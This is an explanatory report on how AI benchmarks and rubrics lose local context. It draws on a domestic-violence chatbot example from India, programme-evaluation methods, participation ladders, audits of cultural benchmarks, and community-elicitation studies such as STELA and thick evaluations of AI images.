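# Local context in AI evaluation criteria and policy recommendations

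## What local context is and how evaluations lose it

Local context means the facts about a place's history, resources, values, and law and politics that change what counts as a good answer or outcome there. An AI evaluation is a test of how well a system does something. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Because the items and the rule are fixed, anyone can run the same test on two systems and compare the results. But an answer that deserves full marks in one district can be useless or even risky in another, and it will get the same mark in both unless someone wrote the difference into the benchmark.

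The problem is older than AI. Political scientists ran into it when they tried to compare democracy across countries, and anthropologists built much of their discipline around it. AI researchers have borrowed from both fields.

*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), contains a small example that shows most of the difficulty. CIP works on democratic approaches to AI and helped to build Samiksha, an evaluation project in India. In the example, a woman writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English. She says that her husband sometimes hits her, and asks whether she can do anything for her safety without sending him to jail. The chatbot answers in English that under Section 4 of the "Protection of Women Against Domestic Violence Act, 2005" she can complain to a Protection Officer or apply to a magistrate for relief.

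CIP calls this reply technically correct and expects that it would pass most AI benchmarks. Both routes in it exist, but two details are wrong. The law is the Parliament of India's *The Protection of Women from Domestic Violence Act, 2005*, with "from" where the chatbot has "against". Section 4 covers only giving information to a Protection Officer, while the application to a magistrate comes under Section 12. The bigger failing is that the woman asked how to be safe without jailing her husband, and the reply leaves out whether the procedure would jail him.

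CIP presents two other replies alongside it, both in her own mix of languages. One, which draws on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi, asks whether she would like to talk to a counsellor first and gives her the number of a confidential 24-hour women's helpline. The other, which draws on legal organisations in South India, explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, which is different from sending him to prison. This answer is better, but it omits that Section 31 of the Act sets a penalty for breaching such an order, so the order remains different from a prison sentence only as long as he obeys it.

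The scenario is an illustration. CIP doesn't name a chatbot or say how often real systems answer this way. The scenario is useful because it shows four kinds of context.

Her worry about jail has a basis in older Indian law. The introduction to *The Protection of Women from Domestic Violence Act, 2005* (2005), in the copy that the state government of Tripura publishes, explains that a husband's cruelty was already an offence under the Indian Penal Code, but that civil law did not fully deal with violence at home. The 2005 Act was meant to supply a civil remedy. Someone whose family knew only the older law has good reason to think that a complaint leads to prison.

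Local context also includes what resources are available. The reply sends her to a Protection Officer, but there may not be one. The Supreme Court of India found the supply of these officers far from satisfactory in some states, according to an order on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian legal documents. In May 2025, twenty years after the Act, the Court directed every state and union territory to designate officers at district and sub-district level, according to OrissaPOST's *Designate protection officers to ensure safety of women from domestic abuse* (2025).

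Her question shows that she values both her own safety and her husband's release from prison. An adviser who treats wanting his release as a mistake isn't answering the question she asked.

Law and politics are part of local context because a woman gets from a statute only what a government actually provides. The Act is national, but the states have to appoint the officers. Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court directs implementation of Domestic Violence Act* recounts that the Court's order came from a 2021 petition in which the group We the Women of India also asked for shelter homes and awareness campaigns.

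These kinds of context overlap (the missing officer is a shortage with a political cause), but they are worth separating because different people know them. A lawyer anywhere can look up the text of the Act. A local counsellor knows whether a Protection Officer is available, and only the woman knows what she is willing to risk. An answer key written from the statute includes only what the lawyer knows.

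### From an idea to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot gives helpful advice about domestic violence. Helpfulness is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. To score it, the evaluator needs criteria, which are stated conditions that an output meets or fails, such as "names a law that applies". A list of criteria is called a rubric. Either people or a second AI model can apply it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI models for this as increasingly common when the outputs are AI-generated images.

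The standard account of how to get from a construct to a score comes from political science. Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) distinguishes four levels. The background concept is all the various meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that one group of researchers adopts. The instrument turns that definition into a procedure, and the measurements are the results of that procedure. Researchers can also revise the definition when the scores look wrong.

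Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this scheme to generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as their worked example. The background concept covers every possible group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematize it, they choose some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and search the research literature for observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They count each sign and add the counts to get a score for each output. They then decide on the instrument, which includes who will do the counting, with what guidelines and after what training. To apply it, they must also choose which outputs to examine. Examining outputs from ordinary use answers a different question from examining outputs that someone provoked on purpose.

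Local facts can drop out at every step of this, and the woman's question shows how.

An evaluation can first lose local context when the evaluator defines the construct or skips that step. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept to the instrument without a definition in between. Two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the online workers who helped to produce them had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation counts. An evaluator who makes the same jump with "helpful" might write down that a good reply cites a real law, offers a next step and stays polite. The chatbot's reply meets all three criteria, but nobody considered whether the woman's condition mattered, because nobody had defined what "helpful"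 means to a person in her position.

Evaluations can also lose local context through the choice of markers and test questions. A marker in another country can check that the Act exists, but probably can't say whether the district has a Protection Officer. If every test question is in formal English, a system that handles mixed Hindi and English badly loses no marks for it.

Local context can be lost at a final stage, when someone applies an existing score in a new setting. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Wallach and colleagues insist that validity in one context doesn't guarantee validity in another, so an instrument that was good enough in one needs checking again in the next. Adcock and Collier give an example from a five-country study of political participation. Joining a party meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries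 but something else in the United States, so the researchers counted work on election campaigns there instead, in order to measure the same concept.

The first of these losses is probably the worst. If the definition leaves out a fact, the rubric gives no marks for it, so better markers and more questions will not restore it. Definition is also the step where people without technical training can most easily take part, because arguing about what "helpful" should mean takes no knowledge of how the scoring software works. Wallach and colleagues emphasize this ease of participation. However, they argue from examples in a position paper and do not test whether evaluators who follow the chain produce better evaluations, and they say plainly that the framework is no cure-all.

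### Thin and thick description

If the definition has to contain the local facts, someone must first describe them, and an accurate description can still leave them out. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) takes the usual terms for this difference, thin and thick description, from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined two boys, each rapidly closing his right eyelid. One has a twitch. The other is winking, deliberately sending a friend a message in a code they share, without the rest of the company noticing. A camera would record the same movement for both. Ryle then adds a third boy, who parodies the wink to make his friends laugh and practises alone at a mirror, again with the same movement. A thin description covers only the eyelid, while a thick description includes what the boy is doing, which nobody can describe without knowing the code, the friend and the joke.

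Geertz thought this described the anthropologist's whole job, and he illustrated it with a story from his field notes. In the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, robbers from a Berber tribe in revolt against the French attacked a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his guests. A customary trade pact entitled Cohen to an indemnity worth several times his losses, but the French had abolished the pact. Cohen went to collect anyway, with his sheikh and a few armed men. They seized the tribe's flock, and after a long talk the two sides agreed on five hundred sheep as damages. The French refused to believe Cohen's account, accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

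Everyone involved could see the sheep, but Cohen and the Berbers took them as a debt paid under rules both sides knew, while the French took them as evidence of dealings with the enemy. Geertz attributed what followed to a mismatch between the Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation that met there.

The chatbot's reply can also be described thinly or thickly. In a thin description, the reply names a statute, an official and a court, all of which a checklist can detect. In a thicker one, a frightened woman asks for a way to be safe that spares her husband, and receives a legal procedure in a language she had only partly used. Both descriptions are accurate, but an evaluator who has only the thin one will write criteria that the reply meets.

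Thick description has a drawback, which Geertz admitted. What anthropologists call data, he wrote, are "our own constructions of other people's constructions", and he compared the work to literary criticism. Two careful observers can produce different accounts, with no standard for deciding which is right. So a thick description can't replace a score. It should come before the definition, as material for writing criteria that include the woman's condition. Some AI researchers have recently argued for "thick evaluations" on this model.

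### What existing benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks about culture can lose local context too, even though local knowledge is their subject. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 of them and found four ways of framing culture. Some treat it as knowledge and test whether a model can recognise foods, holidays and customs. Others treat it as preference, a set of shared moral or social attitudes that can be surveyed. A third group treats it as dynamics, something people do in a given situation through talk and stories, and a fourth looks for bias, meaning stereotypes in what a model writes. Most of the prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference. These are relatively thin accounts of culture, because a list of festivals or an average survey answer can be accurate for a country but give very little information about a person in it.

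They then identify six recurring faults. The counts below are theirs, and the last column shows where each fault falls on the measurement chain.

| Fault | Example | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material from online platforms, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit's communities | 20 | Choice of data |
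| Countries stand in for cultures | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 6 | Definition |
| A few annotators stand in for a whole group | BBQ and CASA, among others | 16 | Instrument |
| Survey scales or yes-or-no answers stand in for moral judgement | Moral Bench rests on a theory built from narrow, mostly Western samples | 7 | Instrument |
| The majority's answer counts as the truth | Social Chemistry 101 collects varied reasoning but keeps the commonest answers | 6 | Instrument |
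| Questions lack their historical and political setting | CulturalAtlas reduces culture to trivia | 4 | Test items |

AlKhamissi and colleagues' tally has 21 rows, although they describe 20 benchmarks in the text, and the two don't always agree. For example, they criticise BBQ in the text for removing context but leave that box empty in the tally. They picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the selection represents the field. They left out several datasets that try to do better, and they did not study whether a better benchmark leads to a system that serves people better. Their close reading is good evidence that well-known tests have these faults, but poor evidence of how common the faults are elsewhere.

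They blame the faults on the field's drive for scale and numbers, and Johnson and colleagues describe the same tension. Developers want tests they can repeat automatically on every new model, but the features that make a test easy to repeat (one answer key, short questions, a label for each country) often remove local context. This seems right, and it suggests that more goodwill from benchmark designers would not be enough to fix the faults.

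MMLU, a general benchmark, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, compiled from English-language sources. For years developers tested models in other languages by translating it. To count how many questions depend on local knowledge, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 50 from each subject, 2,850 in all, for *Global MMLU*. Their 200 annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and the study counted a type of knowledge as required if at least half of them marked it.

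By that standard, 28% of the questions needed such knowledge. Among the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, followed by South Asian at 4%, while African cultures had 1.1%. Among the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. About three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. The questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, are explicitly about moral standards in the US, so a Yoruba translation still tests whether a model knows American moral standards.

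The team also tested 14 models that were current at the time. Their rankings varied more across languages on the culture-dependent questions than on the neutral ones, with an average of 5.7 rank changes against 3.4. Culture may not explain all of that gap, because the two sets covered different subjects. More than half of the culture-dependent questions came from the humanities and hardly any from science, while science and mathematics made up 45% of the neutral set, so part of the difference could reflect which subjects a model is good at. The models are also long out of date. The count of questions is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on them.

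Even so, it probably understates how much of MMLU depends on place. The annotators tagged every sampled question in Clinical Knowledge as free of cultural, regional and dialect knowledge. That may well be fair as far as culture goes, but the right care for a patient often depends on which drugs, tests and staff a clinic has, and the annotators' form did not cover those.

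## How programme evaluation and design have fitted criteria to a place

The annotators who sorted MMLU's questions could tag only the kinds of knowledge listed on their form. Programme evaluators, who judge organised efforts such as a school course, a hospice service or a scheme against burglary, faced the same limit decades ago. Many wrote down a programme's goals, picked tests for those goals and spent little time observing the programme. Others developed ways to let local conditions change the criteria. These methods differ in what evidence they use and, more importantly, in who makes the final decision.

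### Letting people in a place shape the criteria

Stake (1975), in *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation*, called the goals-first approach "preordinate" and proposed responsive evaluation as an alternative. In his definition, a responsive evaluator attends more to what happens in a programme than to what its planners intended, supplies the information the audience needs, and reports success and failure as people with different values see them.

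Stake organised his work around issues rather than objectives. When he and Craig Gjerde evaluated the Twin City Institute, an education programme in Minneapolis and St. Paul, they asked whether some teachers were too permissive and why so few students stayed for the afternoon. The question about afternoons would have been hard to write without first spending time there. He estimated that a preordinate evaluator spends 5% of the time observing the programme and 30% preparing instruments, while a responsive one spends 30% observing and 15% on instruments. Students, parents, taxpayers and staff supply opinions, but the evaluator chooses which issues to pursue and can keep changing the list until the study ends.

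A benchmark is a nearly pure preordinate evaluation because its questions and scoring are fixed. Stake preferred preordinate methods for checking whether a programme had reached certain goals, and expected them to be more objective and reliable. So a fixed test suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot gives the right helpline number, but it is much less useful to one who doesn't yet know what goes wrong.

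*Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation* (Guba and Lincoln, 2001) requires the relevant stakeholders to agree to every judgement and recommendation in the final report. It separates merit, which is quality regardless of setting, from worth, which is usefulness in one local setting. To judge either, the evaluator first looks for everyone with a stake in the programme, including its victims. Each kind of stakeholder then meets in a circle of 10 to 12 people, who raise their claims, concerns and issues and try to agree on them. Representatives of the circles then meet and do the same. The evaluator gathers information on whatever remains in dispute, and anything still unsettled is left for another round.

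This gives people real influence, but everyone has to commit time and be willing to share power. Guba and Lincoln accept that requiring a minimum ability to communicate may exclude children. If a group stays away because it fears retaliation, the evaluator has to work out its likely views from documents and other informants. A woman whose husband hits her could easily be in that position, and the discussion would then rely on someone else's guess at her condition.

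They also hold that there is no objective truth for an evaluator to find, which is more than local criteria require. Whether a district has a Protection Officer, for example, is a fact that people can't settle by negotiation. A contributor to AEA365, a blog for evaluators, praises the method as rigorous but calls it "often misunderstood and seldom used".

In participatory evaluation, people with a stake in the programme do some of the evaluation work, from drafting questions to interpreting answers. J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore divided it into two streams in 1998, and *Unpacking the Participatory Process*, by Weaver and Cousins, later refined the scheme. The practical stream aims to produce findings that people will use, so evaluators work mostly with managers and staff who can act on them. The transformative stream aims to give power to people who have little, and its evaluators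 also involve the programme's intended beneficiaries and expect conflicts of interest and harder logistics. In both streams, participants share the technical decisions with the evaluator, so the criteria should include what participants think matters.

Lynda Weaver worked with a committee of three managers, three volunteers and a nurse to evaluate volunteers' work in a 45-bed palliative care unit in Ottawa. The committee planned to survey only the volunteers, but added a survey of nurses after an outspoken nurse argued that the evaluation would be incomplete without them, since they work closely with the volunteers. One volunteer complained that she felt like a rubber stamp, because Weaver and a manager had at first dealt with technical questions quickly and without enough explanation. Weaver reports that the group got over this. Nobody asked patients or relatives to join the committee, so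 even this fairly deep form of participation left out the people the unit serves.

### Conditions, culture and values

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out realist evaluation in 1997 to explain why a programme works in one place and fails in another, which asking people what matters doesn't do. The July 2025 version of the UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to the method gives the formula as context + mechanism = outcome. The mechanism is what a programme offers combined with how people respond to it, and the context is the circumstances that shape their response. The evaluator writes hypotheses in this form, collects evidence on each and revises them.

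One example in the guide is property marking, in which householders mark their belongings to show who owns them. An earlier evaluation had identified four ways it might work. Marks might make stolen goods harder to sell, help the police convict thieves, help them return goods to their owners, or deter burglars. A researcher then looked for evidence on all four in three fairly isolated villages, where the scheme was heavily publicised and police visited every house. There was a statistically significant fall in burglaries, and the evidence tended to support deterrence. She suggested that the window stickers announcing that a household had joined, rather than the marks themselves, might have deterred burglars.

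In the formula's terms, the context is a set of isolated villages where everybody knows about the scheme. The mechanism is that burglars see the stickers, expect trouble and stay away, and the outcome is fewer burglaries. An evaluator elsewhere should therefore check whether burglars know about the scheme. A count of marked televisions would be a poor criterion in a city where nobody had heard of it. Publicity looks like a support factor, meaning a local condition that must hold for a policy to work as it did elsewhere. The researcher picked villages where an effect would show up clearly, so her result is not evidence that marking works in cities.

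Realist evaluation needs data on outcomes, and according to the guide it may be unsuitable where there are none. This is a problem for evaluating AI, because most benchmarks assess only the answer. A benchmark can show that a chatbot mentions the Protection Officer, but not whether the woman went, found an officer and was safer afterwards.

In culturally responsive evaluation, evaluators question their own cultural assumptions. Hood, Hopson and Kirkhart (2015), in *Culturally Responsive Evaluation*, reject the idea that an evaluation can be free of culture and pay particular attention to historically marginalised groups. The approach grew out of American work on teaching and testing pupils in ways that fit their culture. Stafford Hood first used the name in May 1998, at an event in Stake's honour, where he explicitly linked Stake's idea of responsiveness to cultural differences. Karen Kirkhart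 had already introduced multicultural validity, which concerns whether a conclusion holds across cultures. Hood and colleagues also trace the practice to Reid E. Jackson, an African American evaluator who studied segregated schools in Kentucky, Florida and Alabama between 1935 and 1940.

The procedure has nine stages, from preparation to the use of results. These are much the same as in any other evaluation, but evaluators ask different questions at each stage. Before they enter a community, for example, they ask who tells its stories and who holds power there, formally or informally. They don't simply match evaluators to participants by race, although it can matter who is asking. In Grantmakers in the Arts' *Opening the Eyes of the Beholder*, a white evaluator describes discussions with young, mostly African American children at an arts training programme. She and an African American colleague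 got different answers, and a few children described the organisation as racist. The follow-up discussion that might have explained this never took place, so the finding remained inconclusive.

In another of her examples, arts organisations with unsold subsidised tickets sometimes told their funder only that the intended audience "did not come". A culturally responsive evaluator would instead ask whether people could reach the venue, find child care and expect to feel welcome there.

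Value sensitive design comes from computing and starts from a value rather than a programme. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe three kinds of investigation that a design team repeats and combines. In conceptual investigations, the team asks whom the technology affects, directly or indirectly, and defines the values at stake. In empirical investigations, it studies how people understand and rank those values. In technical investigations, the team examines which values the technology supports or hinders, and then redesigns it.

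Their completed case concerns informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store in a user's browser. The researchers divided consent into five criteria: disclosure of benefits and harms, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear chance to agree or refuse. They then judged Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer by these criteria from 1995 to 1999. The browsers offered more options by the end of that period, but they still accepted all cookies by default, and neither told users what harm a particular cookie might do. The researchers then built new controls for the Mozilla browser. Trials during that work led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests may start to accept or decline without thinking.

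Of these methods, this one is the closest to how people write AI rubrics, because it turns an abstract value into a list that anyone can check a product against. But the researchers chose the list themselves, partly from American guidelines on research with human subjects. The list fits one person deciding alone at a computer better than a family sharing a phone.

### Being asked and having control

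Most of these methods give local people some part, but it can be very small. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight degrees of participation, using examples from US federal programmes on urban renewal and poverty. The lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which are forms of tokenism, and the top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

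For criteria, the important distinction on Arnstein's ladder is between placation and partnership. People on the placation rung may advise, but the powerful keep the right to decide. Partners can negotiate and make trade-offs. With delegated power or citizen control, people hold most of the decision-making seats or manage the programme outright. Arnstein objects to merely informing and consulting people because it gives them no power to make anyone heed their views.

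Arnstein ranked power over public programmes, not over evaluation criteria, so placing the methods on the ladder takes some interpretation.

| Method | Who has the last word on criteria | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | The evaluator, after hearing many people | Consultation |
| Guba and Lincoln's negotiation | Stakeholder groups, by agreement | Partnership |
| Practical participatory | The evaluator with managers and staff | Partnership for staff, often nothing for beneficiaries |
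| Transformative participatory | The evaluator with a wide group that includes beneficiaries | Partnership |
| Realist | The evaluator | None required |
| Culturally responsive | Varies, but token seats are not enough | Consultation or higher |
| Value sensitive design | The design team, after studying users | Consultation |

Even the methods that give communities the most power stop at partnership. African evaluators have recently applied the same distinction to AI tools that process what communities tell evaluators. At a June 2026 session they discussed "algorithmic tokenism", which Wits University's *Glocal 2026* describes as the risk that communities appear in a dataset but have no part in interpreting it or in the decisions that follow. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *Notes* on the session gives the example of a person in Lesotho who used a river metaphor to describe better access to water.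 Thabiso Lakajoe, who led the discussion, thought AI systems struggle with such answers and wanted community members to check the interpretation before evaluators finish a report. This check would help, but it would still be only consultation if evaluators could ignore the community's corrections.

### An audit of two AI evaluations

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (September 2026) applied the standards of culturally responsive evaluation to two prominent tests of language models. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. On Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two unnamed models, and their votes rank the models. The team scored every SimpleQA question and the opening prompts of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection that they treat as Arena's underlying data.

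Their rubric scores each question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, and higher scores are worse. A question gains points if it makes sense only in a Western frame, if the evidence for its answer is in English-language archives, or if it demands a single answer. It also gains points if it treats individuals as the only actors, if it omits the Global South or views it through a colonial lens, or if oral or community knowledge could not answer it.

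SimpleQA has 362 questions that refer to the Global South, and 128 of them concern Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and the team traced them to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerns the Global South. Someone who only counted countries would have mistaken one person's interest in founding dates for coverage of a region. The dates also come from Spanish colonial records, so they leave out those places' earlier history. The concentration on Colombia is a solid finding because it comes from counting questions, and an earlier team had already noticed it.

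In the Arena sample, 76.3% of conversations were in English, while English is the language of an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. The conversations date from 2023, and the platform's users may have changed since.

The rubric scores are much weaker evidence. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, and every question got one point for its dependence on English archives. In the rubric, one point means that alternatives exist, but according to the paper's abstract, every question requires English-language archives. All 600 Arena prompts got the same point, although nearly a quarter were not in English. To show that the rubric can distinguish better questions, the researchers wrote 50 of their own, which averaged 0.64 and all scored zero on English archives. Without that dimension, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the researchers' questions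 still average 0.64, so nearly all of the difference comes from a score that never varied within either set.

Other scores don't fit the rubric's wording. OpenAI required every SimpleQA question to have a single answer, yet only about three quarters of the questions got zero for demanding one. A program did this scoring, and Zahra and colleagues concede that its scores were probably too low. Two people also scored 52 questions by hand. They agreed well about single answers, but their agreement on individual actors and on the Global South was worse than chance, even after they had discussed their disagreements. One of the eight worst scores went to a question about a former president of Pakistan. A benchmark designer could therefore improve the average by deleting questions about Pakistan, which a culturally responsive evaluator would not want.

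Zahra and colleagues then propose six principles, which are separate from the six scoring dimensions:

- **Context primacy:** take criteria from the places and communities that the system is meant to serve.
- **Epistemological pluralism:** accept several kinds of knowledge, including oral traditions and disputed histories.
- **Stakeholder participation:** let affected communities help to define the criteria.
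- **Transparent documentation:** publish the design choices, such as source languages and who the raters were.
- **Consequential validity:** judge a test partly by what happens when people rely on its scores.
- **Longitudinal and situated assessment:** keep evaluating a system over time in the places where it operates.

These principles come more from three decades of evaluation practice than from the audit's numbers, so the faults in the scoring don't weaken them. But the audit doesn't test whether a benchmark that follows them works better. It also falls short of the principle on participation, because the researchers wrote the rubric from theory and don't describe any community helping to write it.

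### One model in thousands of settings

The older methods suit a programme with clear boundaries. Weaver could seat most of the hospice unit's groups around one table, and even then the committee limited itself to eight members to stay workable. Guba and Lincoln's evaluator has to find every stakeholder, but nobody has a complete list of stakeholders for a general-purpose model. Even with a list, there would be too many groups to convene. Suppose people use a model in a thousand kinds of setting, with five stakeholder groups in each. One circle per group would mean 5,000 circles and at least 50,000 people, before the groups start to negotiate with each other.

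Programme evaluators have tried to combine local evaluations. President Nixon's Experimental Schools Program began with three high schools and the elementary schools that fed them, and added three more high schools each year. Each project was to have one evaluation team inside it and another in the surrounding community, and a national team was to combine the results. Stake recounts that obstacles and hostility hampered both kinds of local team. Egon Guba, who studied whether the national part was feasible, thought it so likely to fail that it should probably go no further. This is only one case, and Stake describes it briefly. But it involved a few schools in one country, and a language model's uses are far more varied.

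Power is also harder to share with AI. The hospice committee could take its recommendations to the managers who ran the volunteers' programme, but a rural clinic can't retrain a model. Its criteria will have the most effect on the decisions it can make: whether to use a model, for which questions and with what instructions.

Some evaluation criteria and methods can be reused in new settings. The criteria for informed consent worked on two mass-market browsers, but browsers ask for consent in much the same way everywhere. A chatbot may discuss a court order in one conversation and a crop disease in the next. Realist hypotheses can be reused because each one includes its conditions, and an evaluator in a new district can check whether they hold there. The questions used in culturally responsive evaluation can also be reused, as long as evaluators answer them anew in each place.

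Under Guba and Lincoln's distinction between merit and worth, a general benchmark can measure a model's merit at best. Its worth depends on the particular use, such as giving advice on domestic violence in one Indian district. A use like that is about the size of the programmes these evaluators devised their methods for, so it makes sense to write local criteria for each use rather than for the model as a whole. The company that builds the model would still have many local verdicts to combine, and these methods give it no proven way to do so.

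## Gathering descriptions from people who know the place

Local criteria for a particular use have to start from what people in the place know and outsiders don't. Researchers call drawing out this knowledge "elicitation". An evaluator chooses whom to ask, gives them something to react to, asks in a way that gets more than a yes or no, and records enough for someone to write criteria later.

### Documented and tacit knowledge

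Evaluators can learn some of the local context from documents rather than interviews. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, distinguish documented knowledge, such as policies and formal requirements, from tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and nobody has written down. Their examples of tacit knowledge include informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure. They imagine a rail company that wants AI to rank job applicants. A language model could search and summarise the company's hiring policies. But someone would normally have to talk to the staff to find out whether the tool makes them redo work or leaves them with the blame for bad decisions.

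In the domestic violence example, the Act and a state's list of Protection Officers are written down, but it may not be written down anywhere that an officer on the list is away most of the week, or that a counsellor always asks first whether the husband reads his wife's phone.

People often can't put tacit knowledge into words even when they are willing to share it, so *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends adjusting interviews to account for this. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes an old technique in which an interviewer shows someone three items and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. A counsellor who can't define a good chatbot reply might still notice that two of three replies would put a woman in danger if her husband saw them, and that difference could become a criterion.

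Watching people work also reveals habits they would not think to mention. But *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that many explanations fit the same observed behaviour, so an observer still has to ask people why they did it. Recording a counselling session or a clinic visit also raises problems of consent and confidentiality, which the evaluator has to settle before starting.

### Whom to ask

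Researchers tend to ask the people they can reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved outsiders. Most recruited either the intended users of a system or the people who produced and labelled its data. The projects' researchers usually made the first contact, often through organisations, social media, advertisements and formal events. Some projects left out people who were harder to engage or less directly involved, such as patients whose health workers would use a tool. Many projects didn't document how they recruited, so readers can't tell who was missing.

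Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers and concluded that results depend heavily on the relationship between researchers and the community. That seems plausible, but all five came from the team's own networks and none represented a community group.

For the domestic violence chatbot, a helpline could introduce an evaluator to counsellors and perhaps to women who had called, but not to women who decided not to call. Those women may know the most about why a legally correct answer puts people off, so the evaluator would need to reach them another way, such as through a health worker or a women's savings group.

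### What to show people

It is hard to say in the abstract how a chatbot should behave, so researchers usually give people examples, which then influence what people talk about. This happened in *STELA*, an early Google DeepMind project. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States (women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians) what rules a chatbot should follow. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023.

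Experts on hateful speech first listed themes for each group, and a language model generated hundreds of conversations on each theme. The researchers picked a handful that were neither harmless nor plainly offensive, to find where people drew the line. Participants rated each conversation for appropriateness and explained their rating. They then discussed it for part of a 90-minute session and rated it again. In the first session for each group, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the team used the answers to choose conversations for the second session.

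In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replies that five years as a software engineer mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge this and to refer the user to someone who could. Two of the researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

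Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the published rules for three AI models of the time: Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. The community rules put more weight on impartiality, which the Claude and Llama 2 rules didn't cover, and less on avoiding harm. The examples may explain part of this, because people who have just read a series of conversations about stereotypes of their own group will probably talk about bias. The comparison is also dated, as developers have since rewritten their rules.

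STELA now matters mostly as a starting point for later work. *CALMA* (2025) builds on it with a process for finding out which qualities a community cares about. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), the paper on the Samiksha project, also draws on STELA but collects material for a benchmark instead of rules for a model. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues left open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules.

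### Judging pictures of home

Researchers at Google gave participants more choice over the material. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines how people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. The paper takes the term "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. A thick evaluation covers both the objects in an image and what the image means to the people it depicts.

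Local partners recruited the participants and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. For example, Hindus are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India. The team selected 15 people per country, and 37 took part: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India.

Each participant first wrote prompts that combined part of their identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and participants judged their own images alone and wrote comments. The team deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". Participants then met in four-hour workshops, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. They discussed what they wanted from such images, reworded the prompts to try to improve the images, and discussed the results.

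The first finding was that people judged the images on much more than accuracy. Qadri and colleagues sorted their comments into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What people looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks as it should | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | No beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka, an island |
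| Specificity | Whether details belong to this culture and not a similar one | Clothes in a Pakistani scene that looked more Arab |
| Coherence | Whether people and things fit together under local norms | Women in jewellery at a press club, where women go to protest |
| Connotation | What the image implies | Every Pakistani man has a beard, which participants linked to Western stereotypes |

The second finding was that people's goals for the images depended on where they lived, and that these goals developed as they talked. A Kashmiri participant explained that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity in the West, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. For her, a diverse set of images would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim. In Pakistan, one participant thought traditional clothes represented the culture better than the Western clothes of a small minority.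 Another replied that at least one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". An average score would have hidden both this disagreement and the suggested compromise.

Third, people relied on knowledge from living in a place, often just a small part of it. Someone from Skardu described ten days of celebrations for the holiday Nauroz, including contests to break each other's eggs. Another Pakistani participant had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. A project that recruited "a Pakistani annotator" could easily have got someone who didn't know the holiday.

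Participants also had trouble explaining some of their judgements, and several could only say that "there's a vibe". This is a serious problem for rubric writers, because a marker can't apply a criterion that nobody can state. Comparing three images at a time might have helped, but the team didn't try it.

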